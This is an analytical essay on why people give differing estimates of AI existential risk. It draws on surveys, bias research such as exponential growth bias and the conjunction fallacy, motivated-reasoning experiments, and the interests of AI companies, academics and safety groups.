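People who are new to the subject seem to change their views more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

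They chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people kept the same answer, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered it. The changes depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the arguments:

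| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The evening probably changed some answers, since many more people moved up than down. But there was no comparison group, people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. The audience already thought the danger was about as likely as not, so there was little chance to learn whether the talk would persuade people who thought the danger was absurd.

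Before the event, people who knew little about the arguments were about as worried as those who knew a lot, which suggests that knowing more does not reliably raise estimates. It might still do so among the wider public, since even the newcomers had chosen to attend. By the end of the evening, the less informed tended to give higher estimates than the better informed, perhaps because they had heard strong arguments for the first time or had not yet heard the best replies.

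AI researchers who have hardly considered the question might give higher estimates if they knew more about it, but probably not as high as the concerned group's. The AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, less than half the concerned group's 20%, even though their question had no deadline and counted more outcomes.

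## Which habits of thought lower or raise the estimates?

Psychologists have shown that people misjudge probabilities in predictable ways, but most of their experiments were about everyday matters, not catastrophic technologies. When researchers have looked at AI or human extinction, the results have often differed from what one would expect based on those experiments.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew up the best-known list of these habits in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, mostly looked for reasons why people might worry too little. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

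### What people can remember

The availability heuristic makes memorable dangers seem common. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched which deaths newspapers chose to report. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expected people to underestimate the risk of one.

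YouGov's 2025 poll on the most likely causes of extinction fits this idea, since more people chose a pandemic (26%) than AI (16%). But someone who had carefully counted past disasters might have answered the same way. Availability can also raise estimates when a danger gets heavy news coverage, as AI did in September 2026.

### Optimism

In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events less likely.

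This bias is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody can have a better than average chance of surviving it. The bias could matter more for smaller catastrophes. Someone might give the same probability as everyone else to a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, but not worry about it because they expect it to spare their own country.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, expected Chinese participants to give lower estimates of extinction risk than Americans, partly because earlier research had found people in collectivist societies more optimistic about the future. Instead, the median estimate for extinction this century was higher in China (15%) than in the United States (5%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

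Optimism can also make people expect a technology too soon. Yudkowsky describes psychology students who took an average of 55 days to finish their theses, 22 more than they had predicted and seven more than their own worst-case predictions. Engineers who are hopeful about their own projects could make the same mistake, which may be one reason enthusiasts predicted molecular assemblers too early.

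### Mistaking a curve for a line

People tend to expect steady growth even when something is growing exponentially. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes an experiment from March 2020 in which participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average answers formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, participants underestimated growth over the whole period by 45.7%.

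Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that at least 83% of participants shown growth as numbers of cases expected others to underestimate it, yet they underestimated it too. Participants did better when the researchers described growth in doubling times instead of daily percentages. Even advanced training in mathematics does not remove the bias, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*.

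Over several years, the same mistake can produce an enormous error. In January 2026, the best AI model METR had measured could complete software tasks that take a person about five hours, and METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Suppose one forecaster expects the doubling to continue. Another notices that the length rose from 2.5 hours to 5 over the last 131 days, and expects it to keep rising by 2.5 hours every 131 days. They would forecast these dates:

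| Length of task | If it keeps doubling | If it rises in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | Early 2027 | Early 2031 |
| 160 hours (about a month's work) | Late 2027 | 2048 |
| 2,000 hours (about a year's work) | Early 2029 | 2312 |

For a month's work, the straight-line forecast takes

(160 − 5) ÷ 2.5 × 131 days = 8,122 days

or about 22 years, while five doublings take less than two. The two forecasters have seen the same measurements and disagree by twenty years. For a year's work, they disagree by nearly three centuries.

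*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that linear thinking may cause society to underestimate AI in this way. But linear thinking can't fully explain the public's forecasts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Even if progress continued in a straight line at the pace the public expected for 2026, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in early 2029, whereas the public's median forecast was 2037. Many people must have expected progress to slow down, or answered without working out a trend.

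Experienced forecasters can also be too cautious even when they don't think linearly. Planned Obsolescence explains that Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was above the long-run exponential trend, which implied just under 20 hours. The forecast soon looked too low anyway, because progress had sped up more than Cotra allowed for.

The opposite habit is to assume that exponential growth must continue. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises technology leaders such as Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman for treating it almost as a law of nature. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect, but it is hard to know when. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that AI had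 already passed the point where growth begins to slow. METR's much higher estimate for a new model that same month was very uncertain, but it makes a slowdown at that point look unlikely.

### Ideas that sound like science fiction

Self-copying nanobots, rebellious machines and designer plagues all appeared in novels or films long before most people heard a scientist discuss them. People may therefore judge these risks as stories and dismiss them as childish or melodramatic without examining the evidence. Yudkowsky answers that a critic could call a novel about an asteroid strike apocalyptic and naive, but no one could learn from that criticism how often asteroids hit the Earth.

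Scientists also sometimes dismiss strange ideas too quickly. When Leo Szilard suggested that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate. This example shows only that an outlandish idea can be right. Novelists have imagined both moon landings and time machines, so an idea's appearance in fiction is poor evidence for or against its feasibility.

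Yudkowsky also noticed that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris can discuss the end of humanity calmly, as if it belonged to myth. He calls this an anecdotal observation and cites no experiment on whether a resemblance to science fiction lowers probability estimates. Even if that resemblance carries a strong stigma, large numbers of Americans have told pollsters that AI could destroy humanity.

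### Films and detailed scenarios

Fiction could also raise estimates. Yudkowsky's argument begins with anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 15 and 45% for those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the wheel was irrelevant.

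If a random number can shift people's estimates, Yudkowsky argues, a whole film might shift them more. Journalists who mention *The Terminator* may treat it as something that has already happened once and could happen again, though they rarely treat it as a prophecy. The experiment did not show this, but it is a plausible extension. Films could just as easily lower estimates, since the heroes usually save the world.

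Detail can make a story more convincing even though each added detail makes it less likely. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen *and* that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, though both events together could not be more likely than the break in relations alone. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

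The same fallacy may explain why the median estimate from AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was higher for a disaster caused by losing control of AI than for one caused by AI in any way. The more specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

The conjunction fallacy can also make people feel too safe. If a safety plan has seven steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, which is lower than most people would guess. People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 52%. Humanity could become extinct in many ways, so Yudkowsky thought people would underestimate the total risk. But the unpacking bias that worried Sandberg and Bostrom would raise the estimated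 total when a survey lists the dangers separately.

### Dread of new technology

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) found that people's sense of danger depends on much more than the number of deaths. People see a hazard as riskier if they dread it, and they most dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal. A second factor is unfamiliarity, meaning that a hazard is new, hard to observe or poorly understood. In surveys Slovic discussed, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

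The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found that the public gave lower estimates than experts for major AI disasters. We might have expected much higher ones, because AI, like assemblers and engineered pathogens, is likely to be both dreaded and unfamiliar. Dread may explain why people tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but it evidently doesn't always lead to high forecasts.

People's feelings about a technology can also shape how they judge both its risks and its benefits. In an experiment by Finucane and colleagues, people who read that a technology was more beneficial then judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing new about the risks. Time pressure strengthened the pattern. In a study of financial analysts, the analysts expected unfamiliar stocks they liked to be both safer and more profitable. With familiar stocks, they expected the riskier ones to earn more.

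AI researchers look more like the analysts judging familiar stocks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the groups that gave a higher probability to extinction also gave a higher probability to extremely good outcomes. Yudkowsky came to a similar view. At first, he believed AI promised the largest benefits of any technology, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After studying the technologies in more detail, he decided that those with the greatest benefits also carried the most difficult risks.

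### Confidence at both extremes

Overconfidence can make low estimates too low and high ones too high. In one experiment, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 10,000 to 1, they were right only 87% of the time. In another, participants answered general knowledge questions with ranges that they were 98% sure contained the correct answer. About 43% of the correct answers fell outside those ranges.

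These results are a reason for caution about both the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction from an engineered pathogen and Roman Yampolskiy's 99% for an AI catastrophe. But neither experiment tested people who had practised forecasting and regularly received scores, as superforecasters have. Very low probabilities can also be justified when they come from good data or a well-tested model, as with a lottery ticket's one in 100 million chance of winning.

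### Low concern is not the same as low probability

People often react to a disaster without much regard for its size. In one study, three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the risk from drinking water raised the amount people would pay only fourfold.

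This insensitivity should not affect a probability estimate. Someone could think that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and still care little more about it than about a disaster that kills a million people.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and a catastrophe that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying is greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying, because only extinction destroys all future generations. Most participants disagreed. Among the British participants who ranked the three futures in the expected order, only 23% agreed that the first difference was greater.

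The answers changed when Schubert and colleagues drew attention to the future:

| What participants read | British participants who agreed with Parfit | American participants who agreed with Parfit |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| The same, with zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A promise of a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

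Participants evidently thought mainly about the people who would die, and by that measure a catastrophe that kills 80% of people is almost as bad as extinction. In a separate American sample, 78% said extinction would be bad, and more optimistic people tended to think it would be worse. Optimism can therefore make someone care more about extinction, however it affects their estimate of the risk.

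Coleman and colleagues measured probability and priority separately. Although the American median for extinction was 5%, the typical American thought the chance would have to be 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. In China, the figures were 15% and 40%. When Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. (Asked about extinction by itself, 63% had agreed that it should be the very highest priority, another example of a framing effect.)

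Two experiments tried to change these priorities. In one, participants first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. As a result, the probability at which they would put extinction first fell from 20% to 9.5%, but they didn't rank it any higher against other issues. In the other, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their priorities didn't change, but their median estimate for extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. Perhaps the training made them think more carefully about what a percentage means.

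A voter may therefore ignore extinction while thinking it quite likely. People may also predict the end of the world without really believing it. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites a 2012 poll in which 8% of people worldwide expected the apocalypse that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, yet few of them seem to have taken out large loans in the expectation of never repaying them.

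### Anxiety, personality and the end of the world

The connection between personality and attitudes to AI seems weak, though anxious people might be expected to give higher estimates. *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese study, found a correlation of 0.14 between negative attitudes to AI and neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. People who were more conscientious or more open to new experience tended to have more positive attitudes.

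*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* surveyed 3,270 adults in January 2025. Their average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, below the midpoint of 84. Women, older people and those with less education scored higher. The scale measures fear of changes in a person's own life, so someone who expects to lose their job could score high without ever having considered extinction.

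General beliefs about the world may matter more than anxiety. *Your worldview might dictate how you perceive neutral faces* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which people who see the world as dangerous consistently overestimated physical risks. This belief predicted how threatening they found things better than anxiety or depression did.

In the most relevant recent study, the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues asked 1,409 American adults about the end of the world. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that nearly a third expected it in their lifetime. The researchers then asked each participant about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risks such as unregulated AI and societal risks such as pandemics. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe. Those who expected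 a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures to prevent a disaster.

These patterns remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and religious fundamentalism, but the survey can't show which belief came first. Someone might rate AI as a severe danger because they already expected the world to end soon, or they might expect it to end soon because they had read about AI. Another limitation is that participants rated severity rather than probability.

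AI researchers who had thought most about AI risk gave higher estimates than those who had thought little about it. This doesn't fit the view, held by some researchers, that fear of AI comes from misunderstanding it. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of the psychiatric literature, cites an argument that people worry because they imagine AI acting alone and forget the humans involved. That may be true of some of the public.

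### Does a bias make an estimate wrong?

Writers on both sides use psychology to explain why their opponents are mistaken. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Jacob Coxon's warning "absolutely preposterous" and tries to explain why people are drawn to the idea of extinction by AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that these stories reveal more about people than about language models. Those who think society is complacent can reply that society doesn't understand exponential growth.

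Explaining why someone holds a belief, even correctly, doesn't show whether the belief is true. Yudkowsky advises anyone who suspects an opponent of bias to find the factual errors first, and questions whether the psychology matters if there are none. People can also dismiss arguments as biased to avoid changing their minds, because nearly every uncomfortable argument resembles some known error.

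A bias can still make an opinion weak evidence. If someone would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% however dangerous AI was, because the idea sounds like a film, we learn nothing about AI from their estimate. We should ignore it and look at other evidence rather than conclude that the true risk is higher. To correct the estimate, we would need to know how large the bias is, and we can't learn that from a laboratory study about birds or the United Nations.

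Several biases may also affect the same person at once. A forecaster might underestimate the risk from AI because AI has never caused a catastrophe, overestimate it after reading a detailed story, and be too confident in the result. Nobody knows how these effects would combine, so we can't tell from a list of biases whether the final estimate is too high or too low.

Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. By 2008 he thought this was "complete gibberish", because he could no longer say where the numbers had come from.

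## Do interests and loyalties shape the estimates?

People on both sides of the argument about AI accuse their opponents of believing what suits them. Experiments on nanotechnology, climate change and everyday uses of AI show that values and feelings can affect how people judge evidence. But nobody seems to have measured how much they change estimates of catastrophic risk, and honest disagreement can look the same as bias.

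Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. It differs from lying because people may do it without noticing, for example by looking harder for flaws in an unwelcome study than in a welcome one. The motive can be money or a career, but it can also be loyalty. One voter's opinion about AI will hardly affect what happens to AI, but voters who disagree with their friends about it may lose their friends' respect.

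### Balanced information about nanotechnology

In December 2006, Berkeley, California, became the first place in the United States to regulate nanotechnology. Its officials had begun by asking the local university, "What the heck is a nanoparticle?" *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, describes an experiment from the same month on how other Americans judged a technology they had barely heard of.

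About 1,850 people answered 30 questions about their values. Some questions measured whether they preferred a society with fixed ranks or an equal one, and the rest measured whether they put the individual or the community first. About 1,500 then read only a brief definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as new medical treatments, and one on its possible harms, such as dangerous particles in the lungs and invisible spying devices. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

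| Average score | Definition only | With both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Prefer ranks and individualism | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Prefer equality and community | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |

The extra information made no difference on average, but it divided people by their values. Kahan and colleagues call this the cultural cognition of risk. People who value free markets have a reason to dismiss claims that an industry is dangerous, because such claims are arguments for regulation, while people who think industry makes society less equal have a reason to accept them.

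The effect was small, and the 350 people were divided among four combinations of values, with fewer than 90 in each, so chance alone could easily move an average by 0.1. The researchers also used a statistical test that makes an effect in the expected direction easier to find, though they had predicted that direction beforehand.

People who had already heard a lot about nanotechnology were much more favourable (3.33) than those who had heard little or nothing (2.51). But those who had heard little scored almost the same whether or not they read the two paragraphs, so perhaps the gap exists because people who like technology are more likely to read about it. The version published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), tested the "familiarity hypothesis" that learning about nanotechnology reassures people.

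None of the participants read about self-replicating machines or gave a probability of disaster. The experiment shows how values can affect a general opinion of nanotechnology, but it did not test whether they affect estimates of extinction risk.

### Disliking the solution

In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested whether people deny some problems because they dislike the usual solutions. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then evaluated a policy to deal with it.

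When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology, 55% agreed. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. But the habit evidently isn't confined to one party. In another experiment, on violent break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

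These experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If 40 Republicans read each version of the climate text, the gap of 33 percentage points would have a 95% range of about 13 to 53. Later work supports the general idea. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) ran four experiments on issues that did not already divide Americans politically, and found that people rated a problem as less serious when its solution clashed with their politics and more serious when the solution suited them.

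Both effects could apply to AI. Someone who hates government control of industry may doubt the danger because its best-known remedy is a compulsory slowdown, and someone who already wanted to restrain technology companies may believe in it too quickly.

### Honest disagreement can look the same

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most findings attributed to motivated reasoning have another explanation, which is that people who want only the truth can still disagree about which sources to trust. For example, a Republican who sees a temperature forecast next to a carbon tax proposal may infer that the writer is a political opponent and so trust the forecast less.

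Suppose a teacher, a journalist and an investor all think there is a 10% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and its developer then publishes a warning. The teacher thinks the company would be four times as likely to publish it if the model were dangerous as if it were safe. This raises her odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. The journalist stays at 10% because he thinks AI companies issue such warnings for publicity, whether or not they are true. The investor also stays at 10%, but only because he owns shares in the company and can't bear to think about the danger. Someone who saw only their estimates couldn't tell which of the two men was influenced by a financial interest.

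*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* presents a mathematical model in which this problem is unavoidable. For every person whose wishes affect their beliefs, there could be another who has no such wishes but starts with different beliefs and would respond identically to any evidence. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) makes a related criticism of the usual experiments. When researchers change a study's conclusion or the party that endorses it, they change more than whether people like it, so they can't be sure that motivation caused the result.

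One kind of experiment avoids much of this problem. Participants first give a figure that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then read a message saying that the true figure is higher, or that it is lower, and judge whether the message is reliable. Someone interested only in accuracy has no reason to trust one message more than the other. Researchers have found that on subjects such as immigration, crime and climate change, people consistently trust the message that suits their politics, which motivation explains much better than a concern for accuracy does. Researchers could use the same method for AI test scores but not for extinction, because they would need to know the right answer.

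### What researchers have tested on AI

Nobody seems to have repeated Kahan's or Campbell and Kay's experiment with an AI catastrophe as the subject. In the closest test, which covered much more ordinary uses of AI, Hemesath and Tepe (*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, 2025) showed more than 4,000 German adults small tables of invented results and asked which of two systems had done better.

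In one table, 348 people were satisfied with how clerks had handled their parking permits and 98 were not, while 202 were satisfied with an AI system and 41 were not. The AI did better, with 83% satisfied against 78%, although it had fewer satisfied customers. Other participants saw the same numbers with neutral labels, and their feelings about AI did not affect their answers. With the real labels, people whose strong feelings about AI matched the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, while those whose strong feelings went against it were more than 20 points less likely to.

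Feelings about AI also distorted answers about self-driving cars and about predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. Wanting stricter regulation of AI clearly affected only the answers about prisoners, so people's politics mattered less than whether they liked AI. But only 52% got the permit question right, barely better than guessing, and some people may have relied on their opinion of AI because they found the arithmetic hard, not because they wanted a particular answer.

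These participants judged small tables, whereas prominent experts give long arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and much less in their values. Yann LeCun, who then worked for Meta, expected personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do.

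This makes it unlikely that one side simply cares less about human survival. It doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because someone who wants the risk to be low will also argue about forecasts and causes. Koçak and colleagues analysed only what guests said and make no claim about why they said it.

### Why laboratories and universities differ

The 2025 interviews about automated AI research show professional loyalties more directly. Staff at leading AI companies told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. A PhD student said academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", though people in Silicon Valley discussed the same ideas freely. Another interviewee said people at universities avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. This interviewee worked for an AI company,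 so the remark is weaker evidence than it would be from an academic.

Interviewees attributed the divide partly to academics' memory of decades of failed promises about AI, and to peer review, which rewards criticism. A professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A former company researcher gave more weight to the experience of people inside the laboratories, who had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Some company staff pointed out that believers leave universities to join AI companies, which would produce a divide even if neither workplace changed anyone's mind.

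All of these explanations could be partly right. Evidence since the interviews supports the company researchers' view of how fast AI would learn to write code, which suggests that they learned something from their experience. It doesn't settle whether progress will become explosive. The divide may also be narrower on harm, since researchers in industry and academia both gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

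Culture is an even less certain explanation for differences between countries. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared mainly about making money from applications. Yet in the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others. The professor was partly describing reactions on the social network Weibo, whose users may have little in common with people who publish at AI conferences.

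### Who gains from low estimates, and who from high ones?

The charge that industry plays down risks has a well-known precedent in tobacco companies, which spent decades encouraging doubt about whether smoking caused cancer. Keeping the question open was enough to delay regulation, even without proof that cigarettes were safe. AI companies and their investors could lose a lot of money from a long pause in AI development, so they have a similar reason to welcome sceptics of AI risk. Politicians who want to stay ahead of China may have one too.

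Some evidence suggests that there is pressure to play down risks. Three of the 25 interviewees worried that commercial pressure would lead companies to use automated research too quickly. In September 2026, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that AI laboratories celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution. But this doesn't prove that anyone has played down a risk, and many sceptics have no obvious stake in AI companies. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration kept their low estimates even though Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, funded the project.

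Critics on the other side say that fear of a technology helps the companies that build it. Sceptical interviewees told Field and colleagues that the leading laboratories answer to investors instead of reviewers, and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. A start-up founder thought such companies needed to raise another $20 billion every year. Claims that a machine might end civilisation also suggest that it could replace most workers, which may attract investors. Strict safety rules could also help the largest companies if smaller competitors can't afford to follow them.

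Safety organisations have interests as well. Many depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and a researcher who decided the danger was tiny might lose a grant, an audience and most of their professional circle. Koçak and colleagues note that some critics also see talk of extinction as a distraction from more immediate problems such as unemployment and misinformation. But people worried about intelligent machines long before there was much money in it. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about keeping them under control.

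AI companies benefit most if investors believe that AI will soon be enormously powerful and that the company can control it. Self-interest should therefore make companies' timelines earlier but their estimates of disaster lower, at least for their own products. Anthropic planned to tell investors in its stock market flotation that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose serious risks, even when doing so may put off investors, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

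People who study engineered pathogens face similar suspicions. A virologist may need others to believe that a laboratory is safe, and a biosecurity group raises money more easily when people are frightened.

### Employees who say they mean it

Some AI researchers have answered the accusation that their warnings are marketing by saying that their fears are sincere. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post, describes videos that the safety nonprofit Palisade Research collected from current and former employees in September 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said that the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

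These people were criticising their own employers, which suggests that they were sincere and not marketing a product. But people can sincerely hold a belief that they adopted because their colleagues held it. Palisade also exists to warn about AI, so the videos can't show how common such fears are among staff.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month is stronger evidence of sincerity, since people who leave leading AI companies usually give up a large salary. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that safety researcher Paul Christiano and others supported Coxon's warning. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". A sceptic could reply that a resignation can bring fame, and that most employees stayed. Staying is also ambiguous evidence, because employees may think the work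 is safe, need the money, or hope to make the company more careful from inside.

The companies' behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed, yet both companies released new models the same month. They may have been insincere, or may have feared that stopping alone would hand the lead to a rival. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate that risk and should "just slow down".

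### What better evidence would look like

Researchers could learn more by following the same people as they change jobs. Suppose a group of academics give an intelligence explosion a 20% chance. Two years after joining AI companies they give it 50%, while their former colleagues still say 20%. Selection can't easily explain that change, but the recruits might have changed their minds because of what they saw there or what they were paid. Their answers after leaving would help separate the two, since they would keep most of their knowledge but lose the salary. In the interviews, the four former company researchers had mixed views on whether the path to automated research was clear, whereas current staff mostly thought it was. But four people are far too few to settle the question, and some may have left because they disagreed. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same experts repeatedly,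 so it might eventually include enough people who have changed employers.

Comparing anonymous answers with public ones would test whether people change their estimates for an audience. If academics keep quiet about risks for fear of ridicule, their anonymous estimates should be higher, and if company staff exaggerate for publicity, theirs should be lower. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that their names will appear next to their answers. Field and colleagues promised everyone anonymity and still found a divide between companies and universities, so concern for public image probably doesn't explain all of it. This kind of test would miss people who have come to believe their own biased estimates.

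Bets make it expensive to say something one doesn't believe. In a bet on extinction, the sceptic would have to pay first, for example by giving a worried person $1,000 today in return for $2,000 in ten years if humanity still exists. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 1% expects to get back $1,980, while a worried person who puts it at 25% expects to repay only $1,500. Yet the worried person could reasonably refuse, because a bank loan of $1,000 at 5% interest would cost $1,629 to repay after ten years and wouldn't need repaying after an extinction either. Bets on what AI will be able to do by 2030 avoid this difficulty, since both sides should still be alive to settle them.
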